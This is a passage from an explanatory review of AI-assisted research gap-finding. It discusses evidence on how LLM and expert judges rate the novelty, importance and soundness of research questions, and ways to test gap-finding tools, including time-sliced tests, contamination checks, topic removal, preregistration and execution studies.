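Unpublished failures are the hardest case because there is no text to find, which limits what any search can achieve. If a fifth of the candidates that somebody has already investigated led only to unpublished results, even a perfect search of the published literature has a recall of 80%, and the probability that a surviving candidate is a real gap is back to 0.68. The true share is unknown in most fields, and it is probably highest for questions whose answer was "no effect".

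Medicine has the best remedy in trial registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which record a trial's question, treatment and planned measurements, usually before it enrols patients. An entry can reveal a trial that stopped early or finished without a paper, sometimes with the reason and sometimes with the results. If the results are missing, the entry at least lists somebody to ask. Some journals also offer registered reports, in which they accept a study based on its question and method before anyone knows the outcome, so null results get published too. Neither helps much with the animal and laboratory experiments that researchers try for a few weeks and abandon.

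In mathematics, Tao has complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". *FrontierMath Erdős* reports every attempt for this reason, and Left to Solve, a website where AI agents work on open problems, has a public "graveyard" that lists each attempt the agents abandoned and why. These records can save somebody from repeating an approach, but unlike a well-run trial that finds no benefit, which answers its question, a failed proof doesn't fill the gap.

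For most laboratory questions, the only way to find out whether someone has already tried an experiment is to write to the groups with the right equipment and ask. Researchers who would never write a paper about a failed pilot study may be willing to describe it in an email.

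## Judging whether an unasked question is worth asking

Gap-finding tools produce far more questions than anyone can pursue, even after a search has removed those with published answers. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to condense 256,227 papers on AI into a database of 51,858 problems. Later papers have probably solved some of them, but spending ten minutes on each problem in the database would take more than four years of full-time work.

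Many of the remaining questions are open only because they are dull. If one in fifty deserves a year of work, a researcher who chose at random and spent a year on each would need fifty years on average to reach a good one. The earlier steps are therefore of little use unless somebody can pick out the good questions.

### What there is to judge

Whether a question is worth asking depends on its importance, tractability and soundness as well as its novelty. Importance is how much the answer would change what people believe or do. Tractability is whether somebody could get the answer with the methods and money available. A question is sound if its assumptions are true, and a plan for answering it is sound if the study could produce an answer.

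A question can do well on some of these criteria and fail on another. Nobody has published the boiling point of water in every Belgian town, and anyone with a thermometer could measure it, but the answer would be useless. Weinberg's question about very low doses of radiation is important, but answering it directly would take billions of mice. The Earth's speed through the ether would also have been important, but the ether doesn't exist.

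As with coherence and unavailability, requiring a minimum on each measure is safer than taking an average. Liu, Yang and colleagues score contribution, importance, soundness and novelty separately, but they tell their judges not to mark an idea down just because it would be expensive to carry out. That makes sense early on, but someone has to consider the cost eventually.

A question can be novel because the literature doesn't already contain it, which can be checked with a search, or because a researcher who knew the background wouldn't readily have thought of it. The second kind of novelty takes judgment to assess, and LLM judges seem to be poor at it.

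### Experts and models disagree about which questions are obvious

Sinhahajari and colleagues tested this with RQ-Bench, their set of questions reconstructed from computer science papers. They began with about 200,000 papers from January 2025 to April 2026 and kept published ones from the most cited tenth of each subfield. For each paper, language models identified the earlier works that inspired or competed with it, and the gaps in those works that the paper addressed. A model then wrote the question that connected the gaps to the paper's contributions. People checked 50 of these questions against the papers and approved them all.

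Six models then read the same earlier works and wrote five questions for each case. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap. They scored every question separately, then scored the model's five alongside the authors' question. Only the best of the five counted. GPT-5.5 had the highest scores, and its results for non-obviousness were:

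| How the judges scored | Both judges put GPT-5.5 ahead | Tie or split without a loss | At least one judge put the authors ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 27.2% | 59.1% | 13.7% |
| Side by side | 49.1% | 36.8% | 14.1% |

Scoring the questions side by side broke many of the ties, nearly always in the model's favour. But the model had five questions to the authors' one. If all six were equally good and a judge ranked them at random, one of the model's five would come first 83% of the time. These win rates are therefore weak evidence that the judges favour machine-written questions.

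The comparison with people is more informative. Two experts read 50 pairs, each containing the authors' question and the best of GPT-5.5's five, without knowing which was which. They chose the less obvious question in each pair, and the LLM judges did the same:

| Judge | Chose the authors' question | Chose GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Second expert | 56% | 38% | 6% |
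| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The experts gave the same verdict on only 60% of the pairs. They would have agreed on about 49% by chance, given how often each of them chose the authors' question. The experts and the LLM judges agreed on 22% to 40% of pairs, only two to four points more than chance. So the experts and the models clearly disagreed about which source was better overall, but there was little agreement about individual pairs, even among the experts. This is a problem for users of a gap-finder, who have to choose among machine-written questions and get no help from a general preference for human ones.

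### Narrow questions

The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and made only a small change to an idea in one of the background papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues first tried to detect this narrowness with embeddings. They expected narrow questions to lie closer to the background papers, but the authors' questions were closer than the models' questions. With one embedding model, the authors' questions had an average similarity to a single background paper of 0.61, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the six models' questions.

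A likely reason is that an embedding mostly records what a text is about. A broad question about a paper's main subject will be embedded near that paper. A narrower question, about how one of the paper's details behaves under an unusual condition, will be further away because it brings in other subjects.

It worked better to ask the LLM judges directly how closely each question was tied to one paper, dataset, measure or experiment. On a scale from 0 to 3, where lower is broader, the authors' questions averaged 0.47 and the broadest of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged 1.17. The two judges found the authors' question less tied to its sources in 82% and 90% of the 50 pairs the experts had read.

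Sinhahajari and colleagues conclude that experts' views of non-obviousness are strongly related to narrowness, because the judges' choices of the broader question matched the first expert's choices on 72% and 76% of pairs. But the expert and the judges both nearly always chose the authors' question, so about 66% and 71% would have matched by chance. The matches with the second expert, at 46% and 50%, were slightly below chance. Narrowness is probably a real fault in the questions, since the experts raised it themselves, but these figures don't show that it explains which questions they preferred.

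The prompt was partly at fault. When the researchers removed its restrictive wording, Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions became as broad as the authors', at least by its own scoring. But the average score it gave them for non-obviousness fell from 1.81 to 1.46, so a pipeline that keeps the questions an LLM judge finds most novel may be selecting narrow ones. The experts still preferred the authors' question in 62% and 56% of 50 new pairs.

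RQ-Bench also sets the models a harder task than the one researchers faced. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the authors' questions from finished papers that are among the most cited in the field. A question written with hindsight about a successful project will tend to look better than one written before the project began. The experts worked in the same fields and may have recognised some of the papers behind the questions. A fairer test would use questions that researchers wrote down before starting work.

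### Whether the proposed study could answer the question

An important question can still lead to a study that cannot answer it, for instance because the experiment compares the wrong things. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs notice such flaws before anyone runs the study. From 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, they kept 1,099 whose reviewers largely agreed about soundness. They then removed the results, leaving the hypothesis and the planned experiments. Reviewers had scored 641 of the submissions as sound and 458 as unsound.

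Twelve models judged each proposal. With ordinary instructions, they approved an average of 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. When they were instructed to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, those rates fell to 36.2% and 19.9%. GPT-5.4, the best judge under the ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal under the harsher ones.

A gap-finder may produce a much smaller share of sound proposals than this collection contains. The next table applies the same error rates to an invented set of 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are sound:

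| Filter | Sound proposals kept | Unsound proposals kept | Share of kept proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Average model, ordinary prompt | 92 | 666 | 12% |
| Average model, harsher prompt | 36 | 179 | 17% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 75 | 319 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, harsher prompt | 66 | 250 | 21% |

Even the best of these filters leaves about four unsound proposals for each sound one. It cuts the number of proposals to read by two thirds, but it also discards a third of the sound ones.

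The conference's reviewers had seen complete papers, so their scores may reflect results that the models could not see. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. The published percentages imply that the researchers judged 241 of the 327 unsound, including 50 of the 119 that reviewers had scored as sound. Even people can apparently disagree a good deal about whether a plan is sound.

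The models were much better at catching gross errors. GPT-5.4 approved 77 of 100 sound proposals, but only one after the researchers altered them so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis. The models had trouble catching subtler flaws, and a judge with access to the literature also approved most of the unsound proposals.

A flawed plan is usually a reason to change the plan and keep the question. A soundness check is therefore most useful once somebody has decided a question is important and started designing a study.

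### Newer judges and the wording of an idea

These LLM judges are older than the best now available. Liu, Yang and colleagues had three experts score 72 research ideas on six measures and compared their scores with those of several LLMs. On average, the experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with one another, and GPT-6 Astra's correlated at 0.59 with the experts'. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, reached only 0.43. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other on only one measure, soundness.

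This is a clear improvement on the weak correlations that Bao and colleagues found with earlier models. However, GPT-6 Astra wrote all 72 ideas, so the test can't detect a bias toward machine-written ideas over human ones. The ideas came from six systems and kept their original formats, so some of the agreement may also reflect how each system presents its work.

Liu, Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of presentation by expanding short descriptions of ideas into detailed plans without changing the core idea. For one of their two systems, the average soundness score from two LLM judges rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while the importance score fell slightly. A more complete argument may deserve a somewhat higher soundness score, but anyone who compares a two-sentence question with a three-page plan is partly comparing how much work went into writing them.

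*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a judge that treated a citation as a sign that an idea lacked originality. This penalises honesty, since the same idea would have scored better without the citation. Even when the judge could search the literature, it still tended to reward the text over the idea. The study recommends treating a claim as unsupported when a search finds nothing that matches it, rather than assuming it is true until someone refutes it.

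*HindSight* (2026) compared LLM judges' scores with the later impact of similar published work, and found that ideas the judges rated as more novel tended to have less impact. The judges gave high scores to ambitious, broadly worded ideas that rarely matched anything specific that researchers later published. In RQ-Bench, the judges' top choices were too narrow. The two findings are compatible if the scores depend mainly on how original an idea sounds, since a sweeping claim or an unusual detail can make an idea sound original.

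### How consistent people are

Expert ratings, the obvious alternative, also vary. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one from a published paper in the researcher's field. Zhang and colleagues used the same published idea in both rounds without telling the participants.

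The intraclass correlation between the two overall scores for that idea was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their first score. One person's score had to change by about 4.4 points on the ten-point scale before the researchers could be confident it was more than noise. The average score rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The title's claim of drift is therefore stronger than the evidence for it, though the study shows more clearly that individuals were inconsistent.

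Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how strongly each of eight qualities predicted the overall score researchers gave. Clarity was one of the two strongest predictors, ahead of originality. This is only an association, but it suggests that people may also reward an idea for being well written.

Between the rounds, the team adjusted an LLM judge to match the first set of ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher, but an idea repeated unchanged in both rounds rose by 0.44. Without the repeated idea, the team would probably have reported a success. After subtracting its rise, the estimated improvement was −0.16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so the adjustment may have helped a little or not at all.

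People disagree with each other even more than they disagree with their own earlier judgments. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, had 48 journal editors and board members and 174 junior researchers sort short descriptions of management research into four levels of quality. Agreement within the two panels, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.03 and 0.05, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

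Averaging several ratings helps because individual quirks partly cancel out. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), three doctoral students rated 20 ideas, and on one measure of novelty their scores had an average pairwise correlation of only 0.14. An LLM judge's scores had a correlation of 0.50 with the students' average. Part of that difference comes from the averaging, but a fourth student as consistent as the other three would be expected to reach only about 0.22. The LLM's correlation was higher, although 20 ideas is a very small sample.

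When experts agree this little with each other, a judge that agrees with them just as much has met only a low standard. It could do so by favoring clear writing, as the experts do.

### Judges trained on what a community rewards

Individual ratings are noisy, so one alternative is to train a judge on a field's collective decisions, such as what it publishes and cites. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 720,341 pairs of papers. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. A model read the two titles and abstracts, guessed which paper had more citations, and was rewarded when it was right.

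The best trained judge was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. An answer counted as correct only if the judge gave it with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would have scored about 25%. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% with no special training, so the trained judge's main advantage is that it is much smaller and cheaper to run.

Tong and colleagues tested the judge on pairs of papers connected to the same academic, and on pairs about very similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the judge hasn't just learned to recognise famous authors or fashionable subjects. It also picked the paper with the higher review scores in 88.5% of pairs from ICLR, although its training didn't include reviews.

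But the judge also predicted which papers would get more attention online, with 86.3% accuracy. This suggests that it has learned what makes a paper appealing to an audience, which only partly overlaps with importance. In a published example, it correctly predicted that a paper on an algorithm for training language models would get more citations than one on generating training data. Its reasons included "citation momentum" and the longer useful life of algorithms. Those are sensible reasons to expect more citations, but they would help much less in deciding whether either question was worth asking.

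This difference matters more for a gap-finder, because the answer to a question that no existing community would think of has no ready audience and may attract few citations at first, even if it is important. Citations don't always favour crowded subjects, as the papers on little-studied genes showed, but a judge trained on citations has no other standard. A measuring technique can also collect citations faster than a deep result because more people can use it. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) argues that such metrics reflect visibility, prestige and networks more than quality, and instead asks models to choose among future directions for a piece of research.

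A measure can also depend on popularity in a less obvious way. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) scores papers' innovation by combining seven qualities. The weights are based on which qualities best predicted citations and journal impact among 998 quantum physics papers, but they are applied to every discipline. A high score therefore partly means that a paper resembles successful work in quantum physics.

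Gong and colleagues trained their judges on journal tiers instead of citations. They argue that citations build up over years and depend on a paper's journal and its authors' networks, while an editor has to decide before any of that happens. Of these tests, theirs is the closest to judging a question alone, because the judges read only a paper's research question and theoretical framing, without its methods or results. From that, they predicted which of four journal tiers the paper was published in.

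In management, the best judge was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the majority vote of the editors and board members and 31.1% for the average of 11 leading LLMs. Across eight social sciences, the best judges scored between 55.0% and 85.5%. These results show that a question and its framing carry a lot of information about where a paper will appear. But the judge had trained on thousands of examples of the same classification task, so its higher score doesn't show that it is better than an editor at deciding what is worth studying. If a field undervalues a subject, a judge trained on that field's papers will undervalue it too. Every description also came from a published paper, so the judges were neither trained nor tested on the hopeless questions that a gap-finder produces in large numbers.

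The evidence about unfinished ideas is more direct, but limited. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) used a judge from Tong and colleagues' project to compare proposals. The judge agreed with human annotators about likely impact in 46 of 60 cases, but the annotators were guessing too, since nobody had carried out the proposals.

Tong and colleagues also used a citation-trained judge to train a model that proposes ideas. Three other LLMs rated the trained model's ideas above the original model's in 81.5% of comparisons. With an untrained judge, the figure was 73.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from training the model to score well with any LLM judge, and training the judge on citations added 8.5 percentage points.

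Disagreeing with a research community can show originality or poor judgment. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which measures how well LLM agents anticipate what researchers go on to do, states that a poor match doesn't make a proposal bad. But experts compared AI proposals that matched no later research with human papers that were equally unlike other work, and they judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. At least some of the difference between what models propose and what researchers pursue is therefore due to the models' proposals being worse.

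### Combining people and models

A model can read far more of the literature than a person can, so it makes sense to have the model shorten the list of unasked questions and have people choose from what remains. The evidence above suggests several ways to limit the damage from the model's mistakes.

All candidates should have the same format and length, such as one sentence for the question and two on why the answer would matter. This stops a long proposal from beating a short one through detail alone. Hiding which tool or person wrote each question also helps, as does comparing each pair twice, with the order reversed.

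The model should then answer specific questions about each candidate instead of giving it an overall score. It can identify the assumption the candidate depends on and look for evidence against it, or check whether the candidate concerns only one paper's dataset. It can also describe what somebody would do differently after each possible answer. If nobody would do anything differently and no theory would change, the candidate is probably unimportant. A person can check the model's answers more easily than a score of 7 out of 10. Models catch gross faults better than subtle ones, so they should remove only the clear failures.

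Before relying on a model to choose questions, users should add some questions of known quality to the set it ranks. Good ones can come from recent papers the model has not seen, and dull ones are easy to write. If the model can't separate the two groups, users should not rely on its other rankings. Giving human raters the same questions again a few weeks later shows whether they have become more generous.

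People should read some of the rejected questions too. Suppose a model rejects 800 of 1,000 candidates, and experts read the other 200 along with 40 of the rejects chosen at random. If they think four of the 40 are worth asking, the model has probably rejected about 80 good questions, although with a sample this small the true number could be from about 20 to 190. If the experts approve of the rejected questions as often as the accepted ones, the filter is no better than choosing at random.

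At least two experts should independently give each remaining candidate one score for importance and another for tractability before they discuss the candidates. Gong and colleagues suggest letting a trained model judge the cases where it is confident and sending the uncertain ones to people. This is reasonable for sorting journal submissions but riskier for unasked questions, because a model trained on past successes may be confidently wrong about a question unlike any of them.

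Averaging the experts' ratings reduces noise but also favours questions that nobody objects to. A research question needs only one capable person willing to work on it, so a question that one expert rates very highly and another dismisses may be a better choice than one that both find acceptable. Asking the two experts why they disagree will often reveal an assumption that somebody can check before starting the study.

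## Testing whether a gap-finding method works

Experts may like a tool's questions even if a group of colleagues could come up with equally good ones in an afternoon. No field has a list of its good unasked questions, so researchers have tested tools against substitutes, such as famous discoveries and later papers. But each of these tests measures something slightly different from the ability to find good questions.

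### Rediscovering famous cases

The oldest test is to run a program on papers published before a known discovery and check how high it ranks that discovery. Developers have mostly used Swanson's discoveries, which they can tune a program to reproduce. Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, compares this to drawing conclusions from a clinical study of a few patients, and argues that the field is "built on sand". The two most popular cases, Raynaud's syndrome and migraine, were not an impartial choice, because Swanson had both conditions.

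There are few other test cases. *The effect of word sense disambiguation accuracy on literature based discovery* found fewer than ten published discoveries of this kind. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* notes that Arrowsmith failed to recognise the link between arginine and somatomedin C, and takes this as proof that its developers had overfitted it to other cases. One failure is weak evidence for that. With so few cases, a single success or failure greatly changes how good a program appears.

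A program can also reach the right answer for useless reasons. Preiss and Stevenson (2017), in *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, ran a program on papers from 1960 to 1985, and it connected Raynaud's disease to fish oil through the concepts "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". When they filtered out unhelpful types of concept, the connection disappeared. It came back, through blood viscosity, only when they allowed chains with two linking concepts instead of one. A test that checked only whether the program listed fish oil would have passed the unfiltered version and failed the filtered version limited to one linking concept, even though the filtered version was more sensible.

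*Avoiding background knowledge* points out that a program can also appear excellent at this test by suggesting a very large number of connections, most of them worthless. For example, a program that proposed every possible pair would rediscover every connection in the test.

A broader set of cases helps with some of these problems. The developers of *LION LBD*, a discovery tool for cancer biology, surveyed journals from 2006 to 2016 and chose 50 candidate discoveries unrelated to Swanson's work. Each had to fit a chain of three concepts, though, so the set cannot be used to test whether a tool finds doubtful assumptions or conflicting results.

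### Time-sliced tests

A time-sliced test gives the tool only papers up to a certain date and compares its output with everything published afterwards. This supplies far more cases, and nobody has to know the answers while building the tool. Preiss and Stevenson applied it to their program, using papers up to the end of 2005 to predict which new pairs of concepts would appear between 2006 and 2015:

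| Filtering | Pairs proposed | Pairs later published | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging synonyms only | 1,049,250,170 | 526,363 | 0.05% | 44.1% |
| Also removing unhelpful types of concept and links between over-connected ones | 131,199,050 | 213,193 | 0.16% | 17.9% |

Even with the stricter filtering, only one proposal in 615 appeared in the later papers. Preiss and Stevenson point out that some of the rest may be true connections that nobody had found by 2015, and others may be too obvious for anyone to publish. They doubt that precision and recall are good measures of such a system.

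The later papers are also a poor record of discoveries. Many tests count any two concepts that newly appear together. According to *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery*, this favours tools that produce many links over those that produce good ones. Moreau found that "Ebolavirus" and "professional burnout" appear together in the medical literature, as do "Alzheimer's disease" and "elderly". A tool that predicted either pair would get credit for a discovery.

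Enrichment, the number of hits divided by the number expected from random choice, is easier to interpret than a precision of 0.16%. Suppose a tool reads papers up to 2020 and lists 100 gaps, and researchers fill 20 of them by 2025. If they filled 2% of randomly chosen candidates in the same period, chance would have produced two hits, so

enrichment = 20 / 2 = 10

The test does not show whether the other 80 gaps are good. Some may be nonsense, some may have been answered before 2020 under another name, and some may be the best questions on the list. If all 20 of the filled gaps were worth filling, anywhere from 20% to 100% of the list could be good. *Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based Discovery* describes the same problem, that the test cannot distinguish a wrong proposal from one that is merely new. The only way to assess the 80 is to have people read all of them or a random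 sample.

With 100 gaps, the enrichment of 10 has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 15, even if the rate for random candidates is known exactly. The choice of random candidates matters as much as this uncertainty. If the tool mostly proposes pairs of popular concepts, a fairer comparison is with random pairs of equally popular concepts. If researchers filled 8% of those, the enrichment would fall to 2.5. The choice of comparison made a similar difference to Tshitoyan and colleagues' results for thermoelectric materials.

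### Why the best finds count as misses

A gap-finder is useful to the extent that it helps people answer good questions sooner. In a five-year test on past papers, every hit is a question that researchers answered within five years without the tool, so the tool could have brought each answer forward by at most five years.

Suppose two tools each list 100 good questions. Researchers would have reached most of the first tool's questions within two years anyway, and they answer 60 of them during the test. They would have taken about thirty years to reach the second tool's questions, and they answer five. If chance gives two hits, the enrichment is 30 for the first tool and 2.5 for the second. The second tool is far more valuable because it finds questions that would otherwise go unasked for decades, but the test counts those that stay unasked as misses.

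Researchers also leave bad questions unasked, so the few hits at the most adventurous setting of Artiles and colleagues' search were hard to interpret. A longer test helps a little. With a cut-off in 1990, one could separately count the gaps that researchers took fifteen or twenty years to fill, which are better evidence that a tool can find gaps outside current research fashions. But vocabulary changes over several decades, which makes it harder to tell whether a later paper filled the gap the tool described.

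### Training a model to match later papers

In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used the time-sliced test to train models as well as to score them. They trained on 2024 papers from three leading machine learning conferences and tested on 2025 papers from the same conferences. For each of 819 test cases, they extracted a research question from a 2025 paper and collected some earlier papers that had probably inspired that paper. A model then wrote a proposal with a hypothesis, a method and planned experiments.

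To score a proposal *P*, a program finds the ten 2025 papers whose embeddings are closest to it. A language model rates how well each paper *p* matches the proposal, written *s*(*P*, *p*), and the Future Alignment Score is the best of the ten ratings:

FAS(*P*) = max *s*(*P*, *p*), over the ten closest papers

The largest model that Wang and colleagues trained, Qwen2.5-14B, improved from 63.0 to 69.7, a gain of 10.6%. The gains for two smaller models were about half as large. The scores for different inputs are more informative about gap-finding:

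| What Qwen2.5-14B received | Score |
|---|---|
| Earlier papers only | 51.3 |
| Research question only | 62.6 |
| Both | 63.0 |
| Both, after training | 69.7 |

Adding the question raised the score by 11.7 points, more than training did. But the question came from one of the future papers, so the model was given what a gap-finder is supposed to find from the earlier papers alone.

Graduate students with reviewing experience compared 60 of the trained model's proposals with proposals reconstructed from published papers. Each side won 25 times, with ten ties. This is encouraging, but the three students who judged each pair were rarely unanimous. Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent carry out two of the proposals, one of which improved a model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 4.17%.

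They acknowledge that an original idea nobody later published could score badly. The problem is more serious when the score is used for training, because the model learns to propose what researchers are about to do. Taking the best of ten matches also favours crowded subjects, which have more papers to match. A model trained this way would forecast a field well, but it would probably get worse at finding questions with low availability.

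### Later papers in the training data

A cut-off date works well for a concept graph, but a language model may have been trained on the later papers. *IdeaScientist* (2026) describes a system that could retrieve only papers from before January 1, 2026, and acknowledges that this does not control what its models had learned in training. To check, its developers gave each of five models the titles of ten later papers and asked what the papers contained.

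Ten titles are too few to rule out much. If a model had been trained on a quarter of the later papers, a random sample of ten would still miss all of those about 6% of the time. A model that can't describe a paper from its title may also have learned from blog posts or later work that the approach succeeded.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that asking a current model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably stop it from using later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's own terms, so that a model is less likely to recognise them. A model that knows a discovery well may still recognise it.

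The most thorough solution is to train a model only on old text. Talkie, one of the largest such models, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) published before 1930. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, reports that a model with a 1930 cut-off could still sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because some of its sources had the wrong dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a useful check, in which the model is asked about 2,344 historical events to see whether its answers show knowledge of any after its cut-off.

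Zhang also describes a model trained by Michael Hla on text from before 1900. Given observations of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible language about physics without following the physics. But there is far less text from before 1900 than from today, so the model may have failed because it was weak, and its failure is poor evidence about what a strong model could discover from the same starting point.

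### Removing topics from the literature

A tester could create gaps in the present literature instead of relying on future papers. No published test of a gap-finder seems to do this with whole topics, so the design below is a proposal.

The tester chooses 50 topics from a well-studied field and deletes the papers on them from the corpus. The tester also has to remove traces of those papers from the rest of the corpus, including summaries in reviews, descriptions in the introductions of later papers, and entries in reference lists. The tool then builds its graph or embedding from what is left, and the tester checks whether it flags the places where the topics used to be. It would be better to delete a few topics at a time, so that deleting one doesn't damage the literature around another.

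Suppose the tool flags 200 places in all, and 30 of them match removed topics. Then

recall = 30 / 50 = 60%

precision ≥ 30 / 200 = 15%

The precision is a minimum because the literature already had real gaps before anyone removed topics from it, and some of the other 170 flags may point to them. The recall is more valuable because each removed topic was certainly a gap that researchers had found worth studying. Any removed topic the method didn't flag is therefore a real error.

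Running the tool on the complete corpus as well would show which flags appear only after the topics are removed. Suppose it flags 140 of the 200 places in both runs, including five of the 30 that match removed topics. Those five don't count as detections, because the tool flagged them even when the topics were present. The other 60 flags are new, and 25 of them match removed topics. Counting only those 25, recall is 50%. The remaining 35 new flags are either false alarms or side effects of the deletions.

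This test can overstate how well a tool works. Researchers filled every one of these gaps, so none had permanently low availability. The surrounding work also developed alongside the missing topic, and its shape may reveal the topic. Before researchers study a topic, the work around it may be much thinner. The test would be more realistic if it used topics that researchers came to late, long after the necessary pieces were available.

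*Using Literature Based Discovery to Gain Insights Into the Metabolomic Processes* describes the closest established test, which developers of link-prediction programs often use. They remove some true links from a graph and check whether the program can restore them. This is much easier than finding a missing subject, because both concepts in each removed link are still in the graph, along with all their other links.

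Deleting papers has little effect on a language model already trained on them. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes removing a known result from the model itself through "unlearning", a set of techniques for removing particular knowledge from a trained model. The tester would also remove the result's paraphrases, the intermediate steps that lead to it, and any chain of other facts from which it follows. The tester would then check whether the model could derive the result again from permitted starting points. Yang suggests starting with a theorem of moderate difficulty, since proof-checking software could verify the answer.

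Yang did not run the experiment, and current unlearning methods may not be good enough for it. Other researchers have found that a little further training can restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. The proposal also gives the model the target, so the experiment would test whether the model can answer a question but not whether it would identify that question as a gap.

### Registering predictions in advance

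The cleanest protection against contamination is to make predictions about papers that don't exist yet. The tool's developers deposit its complete list of suggested gaps in a dated registry, along with the rule for deciding when a paper has filled one, before anyone can know the results. This also stops them from adjusting the tool until it succeeds or reporting only the successful suggestions.

Publishing the list can change the outcome, as Swanson's paper on magnesium and migraine probably did. Developers can avoid this by keeping the list secret and publishing only its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the list that anyone can use later to confirm the list hasn't changed.

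The effect of publishing gaps is worth measuring because it is close to what a gap-finder is for. Suppose a tool lists 200 gaps, and its developers publish 100 at random and keep the rest secret. Five years later, researchers have filled 30 of the published gaps and 12 of the secret ones. The 12 measure how well the tool predicts what researchers do anyway. The difference of 18 estimates how many more gaps researchers filled because of publication. Unlike a time-sliced test, this design can measure the tool's success in raising questions that nobody would otherwise have asked.

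It has two drawbacks. The tool will be out of date by the time the results arrive, and researchers may take up a published question because it is easy or because the list is famous. Someone would still have to judge whether the 18 extra answers were worth having.

### Carrying out the research

The most direct test is to carry out the research and see the results. Two linked studies did this with ideas about language models. The first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), recruited 49 researchers to write one idea each within ten days, on topics such as factual accuracy or social bias. For every human idea, a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one on the same topic. The system wrote 4,000 candidates per topic, removed near-duplicates, and ranked the roughly 5% that remained. A third group contained ideas from the same system that one of the study's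 own researchers had picked by hand.

A language model rewrote every idea in a standard style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the human ideas from the machine ones were right only half the time. Seventy-nine researchers then reviewed the ideas without knowing who or what had written them, and rated the machine ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones and perhaps slightly less feasible. However, reviewers can judge novelty only against the papers they know, and they missed the uncredited source that Gupta and Pruthi later found for one of the machine ideas.

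The second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), had 43 researchers each carry out an idea assigned at random from a topic they preferred. The model had written 24 of the ideas and people had written 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and could change details of the experiments but not the main method. A new group of reviewers then scored the finished papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

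| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas had higher final scores, but with only 43 projects, these differences could be due to chance. Counting each of the 181 reviews separately makes the differences significant on most measures, but reviews of the same project are not independent, so the comparison by project is more reliable.

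Scores from before and after the ideas were carried out were only weakly correlated. The model's ideas that reviewers had found most exciting even tended to be less exciting once carried out. This is a reason for caution about every study that rates ideas without carrying them out, and most of the evidence on gap-finding comes from such studies.

Neither group did well, since even the human ideas ended with an average overall score below 4. A single idea written within ten days for a $300 fee is probably not a researcher's best, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model. The study also tested proposed methods, so a disappointing project may have come from a good question that another method would have answered better.

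### Asking a model to do all of the work

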